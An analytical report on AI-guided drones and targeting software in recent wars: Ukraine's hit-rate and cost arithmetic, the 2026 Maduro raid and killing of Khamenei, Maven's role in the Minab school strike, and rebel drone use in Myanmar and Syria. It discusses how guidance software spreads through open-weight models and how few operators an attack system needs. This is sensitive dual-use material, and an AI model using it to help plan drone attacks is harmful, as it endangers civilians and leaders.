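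Axe dates large-scale use of autonomous guidance on FPV drones to 2025 and on mid-range drones to the spring of 2026. The best figure for late 2026 is for the Hornet, a mid-range drone made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Euromaidan Press' earlier article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving lorries, but by May 2026 Hornets were hunting supply lorries as far as 100 miles behind the front, according to Axe's newsletter, Trench Art (2026).

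Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026), wrote that these strikes were limiting Russia's ability to move soldiers to the front and supply them there. But Russian troops were still attacking in Donetsk that November, so the headline's optimism looks premature.

A rough estimate of the hit rate across the whole fleet suggests that most small drones still lacked guidance, or that it worked less well than its makers claim. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025 (Military Times, 2026), or about 18 for every 100 of the 4.5 million FPV drones in Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports more than 200,000 hits in June 2026. If factories were then making about 700,000 FPV drones a month, the rate had risen to about 28 hits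 per 100 drones.

Reusable bomber drones make the hit rate in this check look too high, because they add hits without adding to the FPV count, while drones in storage make it look too low. Still, if drones flown by hand hit 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, an overall rate of 28% would mean that about a fifth of the drones had guidance.

### The arithmetic of a hit

The average cost of a hit is the price of one drone divided by the probability that it hits. CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20% of attempts to around 70–80%. A $400 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $2,700 per hit. If guidance adds $50 to the price and raises the rate to 75%, a hit costs $600.

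CSIS also reported that crews could often destroy a target with one or two guided drones instead of eight or nine. The two estimates agree. If one miss doesn't make the next more likely, nine drones with a 15% chance each have about a 77% chance of at least one hit, and a single guided drone has about the same chance.

Newer figures give a less dramatic saving:

| Drone | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
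|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone flown by hand, early estimate | $400 | 15% | $2,700 |
| FPV drone with guidance, early estimate | $450 | 75% | $600 |
| FPV drone with guidance, manufacturer's later claim | $440 | 30–60% | $730–1,470 |
| All Ukrainian FPV drones, 2025 | $400 | 18% | $2,200 |
| All Ukrainian FPV drones, June 2026 | $400 | 28% | $1,400 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | 68% | $4,400–7,400 |
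| Russian Shahed-type drone, December 2025 | $30,000–50,000 | 28% | $106,000–177,000 |

The manufacturer in the third row is The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Its chief executive told UNITED24 Media that its guidance module made strikes two to four times as effective and raised the drone's cost by 10%. The table applies that claim to a starting hit rate of 15%. The saving depends heavily on the starting rate. If pilots would have hit 40% of the time without help, as the official quoted by Reuters implied, a hit already cost only $1,000, and guidance would cut that by 40% according to the early estimate, compared with 78% in the first two rows.

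Many of the published success rates come from people who sell guidance systems. The president of the American company Shield AI told Aviation Week that munitions using its software hit at least 75% of the time, while jamming had pushed the rate for GPS-guided munitions below 5%. He has an interest in the 75% figure, but the GPS figure shows how quickly an accurate weapon can become inaccurate. At a 5% hit rate, each hit costs twenty times the price of the munition, so any estimate of cost per hit holds only until the enemy adapts. In June 2026, the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, was showing signs of recovery after a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*.

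Guidance makes defence cheaper too. UNITED24 Media gives the interceptor's price and attributes the 68% success rate to Zelensky. The United States bought 13,000 AI-equipped Merops interceptors for about $15,000 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*. If they also succeed 68% of the time, each interception costs about $22,000, still less than a Shahed. A Merops costs several times as much as a comparable Ukrainian interceptor without such AI, according to DroneXL, so autonomy can add more than $50 to the price. But the maker of another Ukrainian interceptor added terminal guidance without raising the price, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*.

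The last row of the table uses hit rates from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. A ruler is usually in a defended city, and hitting such a city from far away costs Russia at least seventy times as much per hit as Ukraine pays at the front, before counting the decoys Russia also sends.

A fall in the cost per hit from $2,200 to $1,400 saves a great deal of money for an army that buys drones by the million, but it matters much less to plotters. The men behind the Caracas attack could already afford drones worth $10,000, and cheaper ones would not have got them closer to Maduro. A small group gains more from needing fewer attempts and less skill, because it can then involve fewer people who might reveal the plot.

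### What spreads and what stays scarce

The software is the easiest part to copy. In its study of Ukraine, CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision and train small models that run on cheap chips. Russian developers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral models, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek.

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, discuss the same problem in robotics, where researchers routinely publish their designs and code. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program written for hobbyists, and the Islamic State used free software with commercial drones almost a decade ago. Righetti and Boulanin argue that an improvised mobile weapon is now within reach of "any motivated individual or group", whereas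 nuclear and biological weapons remain limited to a few well-resourced actors. But they also warn that even experts can struggle to reuse open code that nobody has tested or documented, and that a finished package is far more dangerous than a theoretical paper. Their argument supports the diffusion view's premise that someone can turn the science into a product, but it also suggests that published research alone is not enough.

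Combat footage is harder to get than code. SkyFall trained its interceptor software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. By 2024 Ukraine had collected 228 years' worth of drone video, and it is offering to share its data with Britain, according to Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*. The government controls much of this material, and companies can train models on it in a protected military system. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

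This advantage has limits. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies often got useful results from small sets of images, some of them from social media. A group attacking one kind of target doesn't need an archive of the whole war. But it lacks the constant correction that such an archive makes possible, and would be slow to notice when its software stopped working.

Ukraine's drone industry uses footage to improve its weapons at a scale that only a state is likely to match. The army chooses which models to buy based on combat results, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the ministry's agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, or several billion dollars, according to the ministry's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026).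 In Russia, volunteers and civilian engineers often invent drones in workshops, and the state pays to standardise and mass-produce those that work in battle. Many people invent drones in both countries, but mass production depends on the state.

Even Russia depends on foreign parts. CSIS identified 705 components relevant to AI in recovered Russian drones and other uncrewed systems. American companies accounted for about 69% of the memory hardware, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies accounted for less than 9% of all the components. The count understates Russia's dependence on China because it leaves out motors and batteries, for which drone makers everywhere rely heavily on Chinese suppliers. It also classifies parts by where the company is headquartered, and American chip companies have many of their products made in Asia.

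Trained people remain scarce too, although CSIS reported that a soldier could learn to operate a guided drone in as little as 30 minutes and at most a day. SkyFall's head of autonomy told Varenikova that the company could make 50,000 interceptors a month but that finding enough skilled pilots was harder. These interceptors still need a pilot for part of the flight, and using the automatic mode is only a fraction of a drone unit's work. Its members also have to find targets, repair equipment, share information with other units and stay alive. Russia relies heavily on private drone schools that revise their courses as equipment changes, and it expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030.

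### The pilot and the soldier who might refuse

The guidance that most crews use in late 2026 replaces the pilot's skill but leaves the choice of target to a person. This makes recruitment easier for a small group. Forces News reports that terminal guidance can make even a complete beginner up to four times as effective. The conspirators in Caracas seem to have relied on military defectors, and a similar group might need fewer of them today. It would still need explosives, a way to learn where the ruler would be, and people willing to carry out the attack. There is no public evidence that anyone has used terminal guidance to attack a head of government.

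A ruler faces a different risk, that his own forces will refuse to attack. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Terminal guidance doesn't remove this risk, because an operator who must approve each strike can still refuse, but it does reduce the number of operators. Davyd Aloian, a senior Ukrainian security official, told Defense One that one day "only like 10 guys" would approve interceptions, and that they could work from Kyiv, Lviv or other countries. Aloian was talking about shooting down Russian drones, which hardly anyone would refuse to do. But a dictator could staff a system for attacking people in the same way, and ten operators are much easier to hand-pick, reward and watch than ten thousand.

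Full autonomy would remove even those ten, at least from the moment of attack. The remaining technical obstacle is telling friends from enemies, which matters most to a force that cares whom it hits. A government defending its own citizens has strong reasons to keep a person in charge until the software improves. A terrorist group, or a government indifferent to civilian deaths, has fewer reasons to wait.

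So far states have gained more than small groups. They have the footage, the factories and the repair crews, and Ukraine has shown that onboard guidance can help a government fight with fewer soldiers. Small groups could plausibly gain too, but this is mostly untested.

### The treaty talks and controls on parts

On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a few can block the rest. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument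 or were open to negotiating one.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

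Dasdan (2026) is pessimistic about such agreements in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that applies game theory to AI governance. Dasdan finds AI harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions. One of the paper's illustrations is the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded drone production and use while diplomats discussed weapons governance. An army that gives up a useful weapon when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage, and inspectors would find it hard to prove that it had done so, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't.

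If governments obeyed it, a treaty requiring a person to approve each attack would still preserve someone who might refuse a ruler's order. It would do much less to limit terminal guidance, because a person already picks the target and so meets the requirement. Armed groups would not sign the treaty, although governments could agree to restrict sales to them. Drafting is due to continue until the end of 2028, so a treaty cannot slow the spread of guidance in the next two years.

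Export controls are already in force, with modest results. CSIS found American processors and memory in Russian drones, mostly commercial products with civilian uses, and Forces News reports that Russia smuggles Western components through third countries. The controls probably raise Russia's costs and cause delays. Chinese restrictions on drone parts have caused Ukraine similar trouble and encouraged it to develop its own. Export controls affect a factory that needs a steady supply of identical chips more than a group that needs a dozen, so they put more pressure on states than on the small attackers Zelensky warned the UN General Assembly about in 2025.

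Righetti and Boulanin suggest acting earlier, when researchers decide what to publish. They want universities to teach roboticists about misuse, journals and funders to reward risk assessment, and the field to agree on red lines and limit access to its riskiest work. They oppose closing research altogether and list intermediate options, such as releasing a system in stages or only to vetted users. These steps could make the next generation of guidance software harder for a small group to obtain, but they would not affect the models and flight-control programs that people have already downloaded.

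## The capture of Maduro and the war on Iran in 2026

In the first two months of 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, and helped Israel kill Iran's ruler. Both operations took more aircraft, spies and computing power than any rebel group could assemble. Iran then fought back, partly with cheap one-way attack drones. By late November, neither side had won the war.

### The raid on Caracas

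At about two in the morning on 3 January, helicopters carrying US special forces reached Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas. Donald Trump said Maduro ran for a safe room but could not close the door in time, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Within two and a half hours the helicopters were back over the sea with Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. OPB's *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges in an American court two days later.

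At the press conference transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 150 aircraft from 20 bases on land and at sea took part in the operation. The United States had already moved an aircraft carrier, 11 warships and more than 15,000 troops into the region. Dawn, which carried Reuters reporting, adds that soldiers rehearsed in an exact replica of Maduro's house. A small CIA team had been in Venezuela since August, and the agency had a source close to Maduro who could say where he was.

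In 2018, the conspirators sent two shop-bought drones towards Maduro as he gave a public speech. A single F-35 fighter costs roughly $80 million, as much as nearly 9,000 such pairs. But information mattered at least as much as money. The conspirators could attack Maduro only where he chose to appear in public, whereas the Americans found him where he slept. The Americans also wanted to capture him alive, which drones could not do.

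American forces reportedly also used one-way attack drones in the raid, adding a cheap weapon to a very expensive arsenal. Two people told Axios that the military used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, during the operation itself (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not establish what Claude did, and Anthropic would not say whether the military had used it.

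The raid killed no Americans. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* estimates that it killed about 75 people, including 32 Cubans who served as Maduro's bodyguards. Two of the dead were civilians, including a woman killed when a missile aimed at air defences exploded near an apartment block. As in 2018, people near Maduro suffered more physical harm than he did.

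The raid is weaker evidence about well-defended rulers than American officials implied. CSIS found that Venezuelan crews expected an attack but still left air-defence launchers in the open without camouflage. It blamed years of neglect, corruption and low morale.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On the morning of 28 February, Israeli jets fired as many as 30 guided munitions at a government compound in central Tehran. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, was in one building, and senior security officials were meeting in another nearby. The attack killed Khamenei and several of the officials. Iranian media reported that his daughter, granddaughter, son-in-law and daughter-in-law also died.

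The strike on the compound needed relatively few aircraft, according to The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), but it opened a far larger attack. About 200 Israeli jets hit some 500 targets, including air defences and missile launchers (Michigan Public, 2026), and more than 100 American aircraft joined them.

Israel had prepared for years. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), an account first published in the Financial Times, reports that Israeli intelligence had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. It used algorithms to combine the images with other data and work out the routines of the men who guarded Iran's leaders. Israel could also monitor mobile phone networks, and the CIA had a human source. Israeli doctrine still required two senior officers to confirm independently that Khamenei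 was there.

*Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) notes that Iran is believed to have used the same cameras to identify and pursue protesters. A government that watches its people to protect its leaders can therefore make those leaders easier to find. In this case, the advantage went to a foreign intelligence service rather than to the protesters.

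One person interviewed for The Irish Times article said Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached. The attackers changed their timetable to catch him above ground, because they expected him to hide once the war began. So even Israel and the United States depended on him being above ground, either by mistake or because, as some specialists on Iran think, he expected to die a martyr. Bunkers do not always protect leaders, though. In September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, by dropping as many as 80 bombs on his underground hideout.

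Technology only partly explains why Khamenei died in 2026 and not earlier. Trump had vetoed an Israeli plan to kill him in June 2025, according to unnamed American officials. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, said that Israel had long considered killing enemy heads of state off-limits, even in wartime, and that the Hamas attack of October 2023 changed this. Some rulers had therefore been vulnerable to strong states for years without knowing how much an enemy's restraint protected them.

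### Maven and the school in Minab

O'Connor (2026), in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, credits much of the first day's speed to the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that gathers intelligence and helps officers choose targets. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven.

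O'Connor counts Khamenei among the targets that Maven helped hit. The detailed accounts of his death instead credit Israeli data analysis and the CIA's source, so Maven probably mattered more for the other thousand targets.

Maven draws on satellites, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. In Iran it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by The Decoder. It also recommended weapons. Claude was one component of this system (Defense One, 2026).

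A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. The two militaries had spent months building a target list, so officers had not picked them all at that pace. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators still get very little time to review what the software gives them, and that "mistakes will be made".

On that first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and early reports put the toll above 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

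*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed and the military had not properly updated its record of it. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

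Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That statement and Bloomberg's report could both be true, because software can work as intended and still recommend striking a school if the database wrongly lists it as a military site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

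Press reports also blame ignored warnings. If those reports are right, someone objected or at least raised a doubt before the missile was fired, so having people who can object does not always stop a strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that who makes the decision matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". When the same number of staff handle ten times as many targets, fewer of them can check each one.

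The number of targets did not decide the war either. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By July, Iran was still fighting, although the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

### What Iran's cheap drones achieved

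Iran responded to the first strikes by firing drones and missiles at Israel and Gulf states, several of which host American bases. In late November it was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor.

Reliable figures for the damage are scarce because governments at war have reasons to hide it. In the June 2025 war, Israel censored reports of where Iranian weapons landed, and Iran hacked security cameras in Jerusalem to find out.

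The prices are better known. The journalist Stephen Kinzer puts a Patriot missile at $3 million and an interceptor for THAAD, a system for stopping ballistic missiles, at $10 million or more (Kinzer, in *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy*, sets these against drones costing $300 to $50,000). On Horowitz and Kahn's price for the Shahed-136, the cost-exchange ratio looks like this:

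| Defence against one Shahed | Cost of one shot | Shaheds for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 60–150 |
| THAAD interceptor | $10 million | 200–500 |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | Less than one |

The THAAD figure has little practical relevance, since no sensible commander would fire one at a slow drone. The Patriot figure is more realistic, though it understates the expense if a crew fires two missiles to make sure of a hit. But a defender also has to consider what the drone would have hit. Spending $3 million to save a radar worth hundreds of millions is worthwhile, as long as the defender still has missiles for later drones.

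Stocks of missiles can therefore matter more than prices. CNN reported that in June 2025 the United States fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of its supply, while receiving roughly a dozen new ones a year. Those interceptors were fired at ballistic missiles, so drones did not cause the shortage. But drones add to the strain by using up Patriot interceptors and forcing defenders to guard many more places at once.

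As in Ukraine, cheap interceptors can remove this disadvantage, and the United States has bought the Merops interceptor and sought Ukraine's advice. These interceptors have a shorter range than a Patriot, so a country needs many of them, along with crews and sensors, to guard a long coast. The ratios in 2026 were extreme partly because rich countries' armed forces had been slow to prepare for a weapon that had been hitting Ukrainian cities since 2022.

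Iran affected the course of the war most at the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait before the war. O'Connor describes it as effectively blockaded in November. An attacker can blockade the strait without sinking many tankers, because owners, insurers and crews stay away once they think the risk is too high. Iran also has anti-ship missiles, mines and fast boats, so drones account for only part of this effect.

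The blockade and the continuing attacks gave Iran a way to hurt the United States, whose air force it could not fight. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeat in the midterm elections on 3 November. American voters changed the terms more visibly than any drone did, though the war might have been more popular if it had ended quickly.

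Iran may have sent drones as far as England, but this cannot be confirmed. On 13 November, American forces repelled about six drones near RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England. According to International Business Times' *The U.S. Military Reportedly Warded Off Potential Drone Attack* (2026), unnamed sources suspected Iran, but nobody recovered a drone, and the drones may have been sent to spy.

### Has war become more democratic?

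Kinzer thinks that war "is becoming democratized" and calls this a "gleeful moment for the underdogs". He argues that the side with the biggest army used to win, but that Iran and Ukraine have shown superior force is no longer enough. He says Iran can win simply by surviving.

Much of Kinzer's argument is convincing as an account of wars between states. More than 13,000 strikes did not make Iran give in, and it could keep attacking with weapons that are cheap to replace. The argument is weaker as evidence that drones empower ordinary people. Iran has some 90 million inhabitants, a large weapons industry and a government that shoots protesters, so its drones spread power to another government rather than to the people it rules. Kinzer's precedents, Algeria, Vietnam and Cuba, also suggest that weaker forces could outlast stronger ones long before cheap drones existed.

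American officials drew the opposite lesson from Caracas. In the Senate Democrats transcript, Caine calls the raid something "only the United States could do", and Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, make the same boast. They had every reason to, but the comparison with 2018 gives them some support:

| | Caracas, 2018 | Caracas, 2026 | Tehran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Probably military defectors | United States | Israel, with American help |
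| Means | Two commercial drones | Over 150 aircraft and 200 special forces | Jets with up to 30 guided munitions, within a much larger attack |
| How they found the ruler | He was speaking in public | CIA team and a source close to him | CIA source, hacked cameras, phone networks |
| Preparation | Weeks | Months | Months, after years of surveillance |
| Result | Ruler unhurt | Ruler captured | Ruler killed |
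| Who ruled next | The same man | His vice-president | His son |

These two successes suggest that reaching a guarded ruler still takes an organisation able to find him, and that very few organisations can do so repeatedly. They do not prove that strong states can reach leaders whenever they like. The CIA tried many times to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and failed. The ability is not limited to the largest powers either, since Israel has only about ten million people, though it also has an exceptional intelligence service and American support.

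Iran's record fits this claim. Iran can gather some of the same information, since Israeli prosecutors say its agents bribed Israeli citizens to map a prominent politician's jogging route. But Israel and the United States have killed scores of senior Iranian officials since February, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, and Iran is not known to have killed any American or Israeli of similar rank. The reported plot against Trump shows at most that Iran wants to do so. Each side can now endanger the other's economy and soldiers, but Iran's leaders are still in much more danger than American or Israeli leaders.

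### Two governments without their leaders

Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to take over their government once the bombing had weakened it. Some people celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets, and security forces fired on them. Thousands of others mourned. A temporary council took charge the next day, and on 8 March the clerics of the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

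The Islamic Republic had a procedure for replacing its leader and armed men who still obeyed orders, so the system survived the death of the country's most powerful person. Jones and Olken found that killing an autocrat makes democracy more likely on average, but Khamenei's death has not yet brought democracy to Iran. It also did not obviously make the government more willing to compromise. Two days before the attack, Oman, the mediator between Iran and the United States, had described their talks as fruitful and said that Iran would make concessions. At Khamenei's funeral in July, crowds called on the government to "kill Trump", according to South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026). Trump ended a ceasefire the same week.

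In Venezuela the United States barely tried to remove the government. CSIS notes that the raid spared the regular army's headquarters and suggests that Washington may already have decided to work with the existing regime because it would need the regime's help to keep order. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president on 5 January. Anonymous American officials say she told them in December that Maduro had to go.

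Policy changed a great deal even though the ruling party stayed in power. Rodríguez opened the oil industry to private companies within a month, and an amnesty for political prisoners followed in February. Human rights groups had confirmed 621 releases by 8 March, out of more than 800 people they thought the government was holding. The Trump administration has collected over $13 billion from sales of Venezuelan oil and uses payment of that money as leverage over Rodríguez.

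On the day of the raid, Trump warned Venezuelan politicians and officers that they could meet Maduro's fate "if they aren't just, fair, even to their people". The hopeful version of the diffusion view expects citizens to make almost exactly the same threat to their own rulers. Trump's threat seems to have worked partly because it met the conditions for deterrence that the 2018 attack did not. Rodríguez knew who was threatening her, had just seen what they could do, and could find out what would satisfy them.

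Trump said the first prisoner releases had helped persuade him to call off a second wave of attacks, so some Venezuelans did gain from their ruler's fear. But this gave them no control over Rodríguez, as the government's talks with the opposition began only in August, and by early December Venezuelans had still not had a chance to vote on whether she should stay.

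## Rebels, militias and cartels with drones

*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones as weapons in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The total includes insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. A single attack is enough to be included, so a village militia that dropped one grenade counts as much as an army of thousands. Myanmar's resistance consists of hundreds of groups, and that war may account for a large part of the total.

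ACLED calls this the "democratization" of drone warfare. More groups than ever have drones, but ACLED found that government forces took part directly in 74% of violent events in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier.

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, a research note in the journal Perspectives on Terrorism, counted 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups in open sources, 91.3% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Most were against military and other protected targets, though the Houthis also attacked airports, energy plants and merchant ships. That leaves about 98 attacks for the rest of the world, while ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 in Myanmar alone by mid-2025. The research note is older, which may explain some of the gap, but it probably also missed many of the attacks in Myanmar.

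Counts differ even for a single country. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two series for Colombia, and ADF Magazine, which the US military publishes for African readers, gives figures for insurgents in Africa:

| Drone attacks by armed groups | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, according to ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Colombia, according to its defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |
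| Africa | – | About 20 | Nearly 60 |

The Colombian ministry presumably hears of attacks that never reach the press. Both counts rise steeply, so attacks have increased, though it is uncertain by how much.

The Islamic State was the first group to arm shop-bought drones on a large scale, most famously in defending the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hezbollah and Hamas had flown drones earlier with Iranian help. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains how the Islamic State built its drone program without a state sponsor. The group held territory where it could experiment, put its drones under a central manufacturing committee, and bought parts through legitimate businesses that served as fronts. Its drones dropped small bombs, filmed propaganda and helped guide suicide drivers through the streets. The propaganda exaggerated what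 the drones could do, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many young people then took up arms, some in regions with no modern history of rebellion. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the army had about 350,000 personnel, jets and artillery, while some new groups had almost no rifles or ammunition.

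Myanmar's resistance groups had access to Chinese farm drones, which some people there already knew how to fly. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021. With drones, groups could attack checkpoints and outposts that they could not have approached with homemade mines and a few guns. Videos of the attacks also brought in donations and encouraged others to start fighting. Arnold thinks drones helped the uprising survive its first two years, when many rebellions collapse.

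Drones did not enable the new groups to capture well-defended towns. Three older ethnic armies, known together as the Three Brotherhood Alliance, captured such towns in an offensive that began in October 2023. The alliance had spent months buying farm drones in bulk, and probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from them. It also had experienced infantry and used captured artillery in later battles. Other groups joined the offensive, and together they took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By the end of the year, resistance groups held over 40% of the country. The BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21%.

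Resistance groups also targeted the regime's leaders. In April 2024 they sent five explosive drones at a regional headquarters while Soe Win, the army's second-in-command, was visiting. Arnold mentions several attempts on senior generals and a report that one attempt severely injured Soe Win. These attacks didn't bring down the regime. Losing territory frightened it much more and made it change how it fought.

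In mid-2024 the army bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China and created a directorate of drone warfare. It distributed Russian and Chinese jammers to its bases, began conscripting young people, and asked China to stop drones and parts from reaching the resistance. China agreed because it wanted to protect its pipelines and other investments and feared the army would collapse. The price the resistance paid for a farm drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 by 2025, partly because the currency also fell.

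The army retook several important towns in the summer of 2025 but did not recover most of what it had lost. By then, resistance fighters and outside experts acknowledged that the resistance had lost its advantage in drones, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by the resistance since the coup and about 570 by the army. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* recorded 55 drone strikes in the first eight weeks of 2026, 40 of them by the army. Both counts are probably too low. ACLED, for example, treats all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and puts strikes during a battle in another category.

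The army's recovery has harmed civilians. Its recorded drone strikes killed at least 191 people up to May 2025, 158 of them civilians. Its jets and helicopters have killed many more. Arnold cites estimates of more than 4,000 civilian deaths from air attacks, over 100,000 destroyed homes and 3.5 million people displaced within the country. Drones have made attacks on civilians cheaper, but the army was already burning villages and bombing civilians before it had many of them.

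The drones also helped the regime cope with a shortage of soldiers that might otherwise have weakened it. Many soldiers had deserted or surrendered, and so many people hated the army that few would join it. In November 2026 resistance officials said that the army had turned to FPV drones near the Thai border after heavy infantry losses, and after stray shells had landed in Thailand (Karen News, *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026). This gives the concentration view some support, but the army still needed many soldiers and sent more than 70,000 conscripts into its 2025 offensives.

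Neither side has won. In November 2026 the army recaptured a village on a road towards Chin State, according to DVB's *Myanmar military recaptures strategic village along Magway-Chin corridor* (2026). DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that two weeks later the Kachin Independence Army, another old ethnic force, took an outpost in Shan State and cut one of the army's supply routes.

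### Syria

On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that governed most of Idlib province, and its allies launched an offensive towards Aleppo. Eleven days later the rebels were in Damascus and Bashar al-Assad had fled to Moscow. A monitoring group, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, counted about 910 deaths in the offensive, and the United Nations estimated that more than a million people left their homes.

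HTS used drones throughout, with help from Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that Ukraine sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to HTS, whose enemy was an ally of Russia. According to the same reports, this aid played only a modest role, because HTS had been making its own drones since 2019. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine's army would use 150 drones in about half an hour.

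Assad's fall had more important causes than drones. His soldiers were so badly paid that he announced a 50% pay rise in the middle of the offensive. Russia's forces were busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly damaged Hezbollah, which had helped save Assad a decade earlier. HTS also had disciplined infantry, its own military college and years of income from taxes and border crossings. Many Syrian units fled with little fighting. Drones that hit commanders and vehicles behind the line may have spread the panic, but an army in that condition might have collapsed anyway.

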